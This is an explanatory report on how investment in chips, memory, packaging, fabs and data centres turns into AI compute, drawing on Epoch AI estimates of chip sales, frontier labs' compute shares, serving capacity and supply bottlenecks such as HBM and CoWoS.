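# How investment in chips, tools and supply-chain capacity drives AI progress, and how to forecast it

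## What the compute stack is and how spending on it reaches AI models

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, and more capable models have usually needed more of them. Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. The few developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. They have used more compute year after year, and technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to supply it. How fast AI improves therefore depends in part on how fast factories, power stations and software teams can turn that money into working machines. Forecasters try to estimate that speed and then work out what it implies for the models.

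The compute stack is everything needed to supply compute: production machines, chips, memory, packaging, networking, data centres, power and software. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) describes it as a production chain that starts from the user. A deployed model needs a trained model and compute to serve it. Training needs compute, data and algorithms. Compute needs chips, which need logic, memory, packaging, design software and fabrication machines. The chips and the buildings that house them need electricity, which needs mined and refined minerals.

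### One chip, from order to use

A cloud company that orders a rack of AI chips from Nvidia, the largest seller, is buying chips that Nvidia designs and other companies manufacture. AMD works the same way, and Google and Amazon design chips of their own. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Google sets the high-level architecture of its chip, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Engineers at all these firms depend on design software, sold mainly by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, the switches that do its arithmetic. The software turns a description of what the circuit should do into an exact layout and checks it for errors before anyone pays to manufacture the chip.

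The layout goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips. In its factories, called fabs, lithography machines project the pattern one layer at a time onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners. Between exposures, machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA and others deposit films, etch them and inspect the result. The finished wafer carries many copies of one circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate dies. The logic die of Nvidia's H100 chip measures 814 square millimetres. About 60 fit on a wafer, allowing for the space lost at the round edge, and defects spoil some of those. A fab with capacity for 1,000 wafers a month could therefore make somewhat fewer than 60,000 such dies a month.

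A process node is a generation of this manufacturing method. Its name (3 nm or N3, 2 nm or N2) once tracked a physical dimension but is now little more than a label. A new node puts more transistors in the same area and uses less energy per operation. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said that A14, the next full node after N2, offers 10 to 15 percent more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent better power use at the same speed, along with close to 20 percent more density. Gains of that size every few years would not increase AI compute much on their own, so buyers also need more wafers and better chip designs.

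Logic dies can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows this gap by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks beside the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of it. More memory lets one chip hold a larger model or serve more users at once, and designers keep adding it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the earlier H200, according to the dataset *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

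The logic and memory dies must then be packaged together. TSMC does this with chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which places the dies side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring with shorter and denser connections than conventional packaging allows. A logic die without HBM, or without the CoWoS capacity to join the two, is not yet a usable AI chip. The input in shortest supply has changed from year to year.

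Dell, Supermicro and other assemblers build the packaged chips into servers, with ordinary processors (CPUs), power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's usual format for its Blackwell generation is a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. Cables and switches from Nvidia, Broadcom and others connect the chips so that thousands of them can work on one model. In one parts list that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight H100s, including networking, costs about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone.

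The racks go into a data centre. The largest data-centre owners, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers, and they either use the machines themselves or rent them out. The building provides space, cooling, backup power and a grid connection. Electricity comes from utilities or from on-site generators, often gas turbines, which are made mainly by GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a country can have enough electricity in total while the region around a data centre lacks the lines and substations to deliver it. Forecasters therefore need to consider whether power will be available at a particular site on a particular date.

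Labs divide their chips among training, experiments and serving. Training sets a model's internal numbers from data, and for a frontier model it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Experiments are smaller research runs that test ideas. Serving, or inference, means answering users. Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at a RAND centre on AI, prefers to contrast research and development with serving. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, he mentions reports that research and development took about 60 percent of the total. Serving can grow very quickly. Heim reckons that if ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute.

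The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. Anthropic is the dominant customer for Amazon's Trainium chips, which sit in purpose-built data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

"Tooling" can mean production equipment or software. When TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, talks about "tool suppliers", he means companies such as ASML, which sell production equipment. Programmers mean software: chip-design programs, compilers (which translate a program into instructions for a given chip) and kernels (short, heavily tuned routines for operations such as matrix multiplication). Production equipment determines how many chips the industry can make, while software tools affect how good a design is and how much of a finished chip's speed a program uses. A better kernel can add useful compute to chips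 already in place, but a new lithography machine adds none until it is part of a working fab.

At most layers a handful of firms hold the market. Akimitsu gives these shares:

| Layer | Main firms | Leading share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% (top three) |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% |
| All wafer-fabrication equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | 70% (top five) |
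| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 92% (Taiwan) |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (top firm) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon | 86% (top firm) |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (top three) |

The figures vary in quality. Akimitsu's figure for Taiwan comes from research published in 2021, and the market shares from trackers change from quarter to quarter. Still, such concentration makes forecasting easier, because the public accounts of perhaps a dozen companies cover much of the chain.

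### Counting compute

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes about two billion FLOP. People often confuse this count with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. You et al. compare each chip's highest rated speed at 8-bit or longer number formats with the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast, so 30,000 Trainium2 chips equal 20,000 H100e. The word "chip" can also be ambiguous. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell chips, he was counting dies. Each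 package holds two dies, so Epoch AI counts three million chips.

Converting H100e to FLOP requires knowing how long the chips run. Ten thousand H100e running for 100 days at peak speed could perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a third of that speed, they would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The H100e unit measures only arithmetic performance. The H200 handles large models better than the H100 because it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, but each chip counts as about one H100e.

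Forecasters also have to keep stock apart from flow. The stock is the compute in chips already installed, and the flow is the compute in chips sold over a period, usually a quarter. With invented numbers:

- Stock on 1 January: 10 million H100e.
- Flow over the year: 2 million H100e sold each quarter, or 8 million, while owners retire 1 million.
- Stock on 31 December: 17 million H100e, up 70 percent.

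If sales then stay flat and owners retire another million, the stock grows only 41 percent in the second year, to 24 million. For it to grow 70 percent again, sales would have to rise about 60 percent. The sales that suppliers report change direction before the stock that labs use.

Estimating how many chips are in use from how many have been sold requires assumptions about how long chips last and how soon after sale they start running. Epoch AI puts their lifespan at probably three to six years. On the delay, You et al. caution that their estimates for AMD cover chips produced and sold, some of which may not yet be running in a customer's data centre.

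### From capex to capability

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets. Hyperscalers spend it on servers and data centres, which add compute fairly soon, while TSMC spends it on fabs and machines, which determine how many chips anyone will be able to buy some years later. Adding the two would count some dollars twice, because part of what a hyperscaler pays for servers passes through Nvidia to TSMC and helps fund the next fab. A lab that rents its compute may record little capex of its own, because the spending appears in the accounts of the company it rents from.

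The capacity that a dollar of factory capex buys also depends on the process node. Huang told analysts on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at N2 than at N3, and will cost even more at A14.

The buyers' side reduces to one identity:

growth of compute bought = growth of spending × growth of compute per dollar

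Suppose that spending rises by a factor of 1.5 in a year and that newer chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar. Buyers would then get 2.1 times as much compute as the year before, if the supply chain could build enough chips and data centres could switch them on. But suppose those limits allow compute to grow by a factor of only 1.8. Either sellers raise prices, so that compute per dollar improves by a factor of only 1.2, or deliveries slip and actual spending rises by a factor of only about 1.3. A forecaster who extrapolates both trends separately, without checking the supply limits, will overestimate the growth in compute.

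The result is a flow, which still has to be added to the stock. In the invented example, sales would grow from 8 million to 14.4 million H100e. Adding those sales and subtracting another million H100e for retirements would raise the stock from 17 million to about 30 million.

A model's capability depends on how much compute labs have, but also on how they divide it among training, experiments and serving, and on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

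Forecasters have reason to look at hardware investment as well as models' test scores, because companies commit to hardware years before it affects any model, and much of the commitment is public. In April, TSMC (2026) said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. In January, TSMC's Wei had said that the $52–56 billion the company then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost no supply that year and only a little in 2027, with the main increase coming in 2028 and 2029. Power may take even longer to secure. Wei recounted that a cloud company told him it had begun work on its electricity supply five or six years earlier, though this account is second-hand and the cloud company has an interest in getting more chips.

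These commitments narrow the range of near-term spending and output, but both can still change. By July, TSMC had raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion, with a midpoint about 15 percent above January's. It can also increase output somewhat without new fabs, by converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and getting more wafers from existing lines. Demand is much harder to predict that far ahead. When an analyst asked Wei in January how long the boom could last, he said he expected AI demand to continue for many years, but answered "I do not know" on whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row.

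## Measuring how much computing power the spending buys and who uses it

Chipmakers publish their revenue every quarter but seldom say how many chips they sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing each company's AI chip revenue by an average price. It then converts the chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) and adds them up across the large chipmakers to get the world's flow of new compute.

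### From revenue to chips

Nvidia matters most here: Epoch AI puts its sales up to the end of 2025 at over 13 million H100e, out of roughly 20 million for the whole industry. Nvidia's accounts separate data-centre sales from gaming, and within data centres they separate compute from networking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the series that feeds the estimate:

| Nvidia fiscal year | Data-centre revenue | Of which compute |
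| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 (Feb 2022 – Jan 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 (Feb 2023 – Jan 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 (Feb 2024 – Jan 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first nine months (Feb – Oct 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Epoch treats 95 to 99 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue as hardware sales and the rest as software and cloud rental. It splits each quarter's hardware revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's managers say on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by its price to estimate how many chips were sold. Price is the least certain input because Nvidia publishes no price list. For the B300, Epoch assumes $38,000 to $49,000, which it gets by adding 10 to 20 percent to its range for the previous model.

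Epoch's figures for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025 show how to convert sales into computing power. About $23.3 billion of sales at $43,000 a chip works out to 541,000 chips. Each is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so together they supply 1.37 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

One good outside check on Epoch's model comes from Nvidia. In late 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weaker evidence because the team changed its price assumptions after comparing the model's output with Nvidia's apparent sales. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the team fixed a bug that had made its prices too high, but the model then estimated more Hopper sales than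 Nvidia had apparently made, so the team raised its price assumptions again. The Blackwell figure, about 15 percent too low, is probably the fairer test of the method.

Other chipmakers' output is harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, estimates Google's share, and adds Broadcom's margin to the production cost to estimate a price. In January 2026 Epoch revised its assumed mix of TPU generations, and its estimate of TPU compute rose 36 percent while its chip count rose only 5 percent. In March, after Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. This removed only about 0.7 million H100e, or some 4 percent of the world total.

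The world total is more certain than most of its parts because errors for separate companies partly cancel in the sum. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of two, or about 1.5 times either way from the median. An error in the conversion to H100e doesn't cancel. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and less accurate for uses that depend on memory.

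### From chips sold to chips running

Nvidia can book the revenue from a chip when it sells the chip to a server maker, before any cloud company has received the machine. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first income. By late 2025 it described that delay as a matter of weeks.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how much this delay matters. The industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the delay is one quarter, only the compute sold by the end of September was running at that date, about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, the figure is 12 million. In later work on individual labs, Epoch assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

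A three-month delay removes a fifth of the total, because the last quarter's sales were a fifth of everything sold up to then. In a slow-growing industry, the same delay would hardly change the total. Fast growth is also why Epoch can ignore retirements, because the old chips are few and slow compared with the new ones.

### What 70 percent more spending bought

On the buyers' side, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that hyperscalers had raised their capex by about 70 percent in 2025 and were guiding to similar growth for 2026. It expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. (The five largest US hyperscalers were by then on track to spend more than their operations bring in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so part of the growth depends on outside finance.)

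Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company's AI business might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221 percent from a year earlier, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the fourth. Tan has an interest in sounding confident, and Broadcom's growth is a poor guide to the whole AI chip market because it sells mainly custom chips, which may be gaining on Nvidia's.

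How much compute does such spending buy? The long-run improvement in price-performance, or compute per dollar of hardware, is about 30 percent a year. Spending up 70 percent and price-performance up 30 percent give

1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2

yet Epoch estimated that new compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. To get there, compute per dollar would have had to rise by about 60 percent.

It apparently did. The dataset that Epoch AI published in January 2026 has a typical price for each chip, from which the cost of one H100e follows:

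| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

The B200 provides 1.7 times as much compute per dollar as the H100. Nvidia first shipped the two chips about two years apart, so the gain averages about 30 percent a year, which matches the familiar rate. But the gains come in jumps, when buyers move to a new generation of chips, and most buyers made such a move in 2025.

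The same dataset allows a direct test. I leave Amazon out of the sums, since Epoch later cut those figures.

Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on the remaining chips rose 72 percent, from $28.4 billion to $48.9 billion, while their total compute rose by a factor of 2.85, from 1.23 million to 3.50 million H100e. Compute per dollar so improved by 66 percent. Part of the improvement came because the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market and that cost about $80,000 per H100e, almost disappeared from the mix. Excluding the H20, the improvement is 52 percent, still well above the long-run average. These calculations use one fixed price per chip model, so the second digit of each improvement percentage is unreliable.

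Other factors may contribute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership estimates that hyperscalers accounted for only around half of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in 2023–2025, so their capex can grow at a different rate from total capex. Capex also includes buildings, which companies can pay for well before or after the chips. But spending on chips alone grew at about the same 70 percent, which leaves the change of generation as the main cause.

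Thirty percent is a reasonable assumption for a forecast over several years, but a forecast for a single year is better based on which chips will ship. Buyers who moved from the B200 to the B300, for example, paid more for extra memory but got the same 8-bit speed, so price-performance by this measure fell slightly.

### Why the doubling time went from seven months to nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that world AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October Epoch AI reported nine months for new capacity. Both figures describe the compute sold each quarter, and a yearly growth factor g converts to a doubling time in months as

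12 × ln 2 / ln g

The January estimate was growth of 3.3 times a year (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling time of 7.0 months. The October estimate was 2.5 times a year, or a doubling time of 9.1 months.

Most of the difference probably comes from where each fit begins, rather than from a sharp slowdown in growth during 2026. The January trend starts in 2022, so it includes the rush for chips after the release of ChatGPT. In its dataset, sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose from about 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million in the same quarter of 2023, nearly a sixfold increase. Over the following year, their sales grew 2.9 times. Fitting a single exponential to the whole period spreads the 2023 jump over every year. The October trend starts in 2024 and so excludes that jump.

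Some of the measured growth may come from wider coverage. The January series has no figures for AMD, Huawei and Amazon before 2024, when all three enter at once. Epoch judged the effect on the growth rate likely minimal. But the three companies make up about a quarter of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024 in the dataset (partly Trainium chips that Epoch later subtracted), and adding that much at once makes the growth trend steeper.

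The choice of window greatly affects a forecast. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies quarterly sales by 36, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies them by 16. The lower rate is the better starting point, because another jump like the one in 2023, which started from a very small base, is unlikely. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. As of the quarter ending in July 2026, Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

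Google's chips show how uneven quarterly growth can be. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter at roughly 800,000 chips, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their compute grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are more powerful. The January dataset lists about 780,000 TPUs, or 0.8 million H100e, for the same quarter of 2025. Over the year, compute therefore grew about 2.5 times while the number of chips barely changed. Extrapolating from the single quarter in which compute doubled would give growth of 16 times a year, far more than the growth over the past year.

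### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five large US hyperscalers (here including Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. For forecasting AI progress, how much compute the frontier labs can use matters more than who owns it.

OpenAI's case is the clearest because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into H100 equivalents (H100e). An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs almost 700 H100e. A B200-class chip draws about 2,100 watts but is 2.53 times as fast, so a megawatt runs about 1,200. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added matched Nvidia's sales mix with a lag,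 and estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A second method, dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 by rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 0.38 and 0.51 million.

The evidence for Anthropic's figure is weaker. It starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put its competitor's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, alone has an estimated 470,000 H100e, which gives the figure some support. For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, the difficulty is estimating how much of the parent company's compute each lab gets.

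Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025. The last column sets them against 16 million H100e in operation:

| Lab | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Share of world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
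| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent. If only 12 million H100e were running, the share would be just over half, so the common claim that frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute depends on how long new chips take to start running. The count leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet.

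Less is known about how the rest is used. Meta and Google run large models that choose which content and advertisements to show users. Smaller developers train and serve their own language models, and other customers work on images, biology or robotics.

Within the labs, too, final training runs use a modest share of compute. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving its models in 2025. R&D had a larger share in 2024, when most R&D compute went to experiments. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. These splits come largely from reported spending, and they can change quickly when a product succeeds.

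### Can the chips keep up with users?

If serving grows faster than the supply of chips, it will compete with research for them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to compare the two in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

On the supply side, Epoch imagined every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 (3.4 million chips, about 40 percent of world compute) serving a single open model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The chips first process the whole request, which takes mostly arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time and must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits this stage.

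Suppose a 72-chip rack serves B users at once, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000. Epoch's simplified model gives, in milliseconds:

- arithmetic: 1.5 × B
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B

The rack can do both at once, so the longer time determines the speed. With few users, the fixed 869 milliseconds dominates and extra users add little time. Above about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and adding more users no longer raises output. Further refinements gave a theoretical output of 640,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. Epoch lowered the estimate to 400,000 after comparing the model with 111 benchmark runs on real machines.

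That means 20 billion output tokens a second for all the racks together. The number falls steeply as requests get longer, to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and 500 million with 128,000, as in long coding sessions.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch looked at software engineers, the heaviest users. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensely as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Google's token traffic and one estimate for all providers were both growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year.

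These ranges are too wide to predict when a shortage would begin. At those growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year, so if supply were six times demand, the surplus would last about 20 months. If most requests are long, there may be no surplus. The supply estimate could be too low because it leaves out 60 percent of the world's compute, or too high because it assumes that labs use none of the chips it includes for research. Tenfold growth in tokens also requires less than tenfold growth in compute, because many of the new tokens come from small models.

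A later estimate somewhat improves the outlook. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity to serve agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Counting H100e alone would have missed much of that gain, some of which may come from better serving software. The growth in agentic capacity was still less than tenfold. By May 2026 rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30 percent that year, and Anthropic had reduced users' quotas at peak hours.

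### When the labs run out of headroom

OpenAI's compute grew about 17 times in two years, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A lab can outgrow the world only by taking a larger share of it. If a group of labs starts with share s, grows by a factor a each year, and the world grows by a factor w, its share after t years is

s × (a / w)^t

Epoch AI calculates the combined share for OpenAI and Anthropic, starting at 20 percent, with a = 4 and w = 3. The share rises to 27 percent after one year, 36 percent after two, 47 percent after three and 63 percent after four. It doubles in 2.4 years and passes 80 percent late in the fifth year.

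The result is sensitive to the world's growth rate. If w is 2.5, in line with the October estimate for new capacity, the share doubles in about 18 months and reaches 80 percent in just under three years. If other frontier labs grow as fast as these two, they will run out of share to gain even sooner, because the five labs together already hold nearly two-fifths of the total.

The labs do seem to be trying for this kind of growth. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But much of the remaining compute is under long contracts, and a lab that wants it has to outbid someone. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. That raised Anthropic's share but not the five labs' combined share.

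Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would then need chip production to grow fourfold too. With price-performance improving 30 percent a year, spending would have to triple annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 9 percent of today's world output. Even if compute per dollar improved as much each year as it did in 2025, spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up the economy dramatically.

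Even if spending stays flat, the stock of chips can keep growing for years, though more slowly, and newer chips will keep improving on older ones. A lab could also move chips from serving customers to research. If it already splits them evenly, this could at most double its research compute, and it would lose its customers.

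## Finding which component limits chip output

A chip designer that runs short of logic dies, HBM or CoWoS capacity cannot make up for it with more of the other two. To forecast output, an analyst works out how many chips each input could support and takes the smallest number:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of

- logic wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
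- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer

Yield is the fraction of output that works. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, and Epoch AI assumes that 50 to 85 percent of dies typically pass their tests at advanced nodes. Packaging yield multiplies all three lines because when a package fails, its dies and memory are lost too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer receives these supplies in a month:

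| Input | Supply | Needed per chip | Chips it could support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic wafers | 10,000, with 42 good dies each | 2 dies | 210,000 |
| HBM | 1.4 million stacks | 8 stacks | 175,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 11,500, with 16 packages each | 1 package | 184,000 |

HBM limits output. At a packaging yield of 95 percent, the designer gets about 166,000 chips. Another 1,000 logic wafers would not increase that number. Ten percent more HBM would raise output by only 5 percent, because packaging capacity would then become the limit, at 184,000 chips before yield losses. Raising the packaging yield to 98 percent would increase output by 3 percent whichever input was scarce.

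### Epoch AI's component model

Designers don't publish these quantities, so Epoch AI estimates them from the number of chips they sold. Its component model covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. It multiplies each company's chip count by a parts list and compares the result with the world's supply of each component.

For each chip model, the parts list includes the size and number of its dies, its gigabytes of HBM, the number of packages that fit on a CoWoS wafer, and the yields. Many of these figures are estimates from analysts and the press.

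Epoch needs a different method for the supply of each component:

- **Logic wafers:** It divides TSMC's revenue from each process node by an assumed price. In the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at 385,000.
- **CoWoS:** It draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity, which were 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025.
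- **HBM:** It counts dollars, starting from Micron's estimates that the whole market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

The dates also need adjusting, because a chip sold in April contains parts that suppliers made in the winter. Epoch assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale and that packaging, which uses both HBM and CoWoS capacity, happens about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the HBM and CoWoS in a quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

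Unsold chips also used components, which a count based only on sales would miss. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and US export rules had left another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s unsold that spring.

If the four designers take nearly 100 percent of a component, they have probably reached its limit, but this depends on whether Epoch calculates the share from capacity or from sales. For CoWoS it uses capacity, so a share near 100 percent means that the packaging lines are full. For HBM it uses what memory makers sold. The four could buy nearly all of that even if the factories had capacity to spare, so the HBM figure needs support from other evidence, such as SK Hynix and Micron having sold out for the year. A low share doesn't prove that a fab has spare capacity, because phone chips may be filling the rest of it.

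According to Epoch AI, the part of supply that the four designers don't take includes purchases by designers outside the model, stocks held by suppliers, and errors in the estimates, as well as spare capacity. Epoch trusts its annual shares more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed lags.

### Packaging ran short, then memory

The four designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 over the year, and the four designers' share of it fell to between 83 and 86 percent.

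HBM supply tightened as packaging constraints eased. The four companies bought 64 to 68 percent of HBM through most of 2024. Their share passed 90 percent during 2025 and reached 97 percent in the last quarter. That last figure is less certain because Epoch assigns much of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter.

Much of the increase came from newer chips using more HBM. One B300 uses 3.6 times as much HBM as an H100 but supplies only about 2.5 times the arithmetic. The share also rose because Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM in late 2024, largely stopped buying it once US export rules took effect. The jump in early 2025 therefore overstates how much scarcer HBM became.

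For the whole of 2025, Epoch's model gives these shares of world supply:

| Designer | CoWoS | HBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% |
| All four | 87% | 90% |

Amazon's CoWoS share is the total minus the other three shares. The four took only about 10 percent of advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm), and most of that went to Nvidia.

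In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at over 90 percent, rather than 87 percent, and their share of logic at about 12 percent. Epoch doesn't explain the differences, but they probably come from the supply figures. In the separate analysis, Epoch shifts the whole supply window back to when suppliers made the parts. Capacity was smaller then, so the estimate is 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers, while the 87 percent figure implies about 640,000. If the four designers used 560,000 wafers in both cases, the smaller supply gives a share of 90 to 97 percent. The same shift would explain most of the difference in the logic share.

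Spending on components more than doubled:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts of the chip | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounts for nearly two-thirds of the $30 billion increase. These costs cover making the chips, but not the servers, networks or buildings around them.

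### Why logic wafers became scarce

TSMC's advanced fabs were busy in 2024 and 2025 too, but most of their wafers went into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in those years because AI chip designers could outbid other customers instead of waiting for new fabs.

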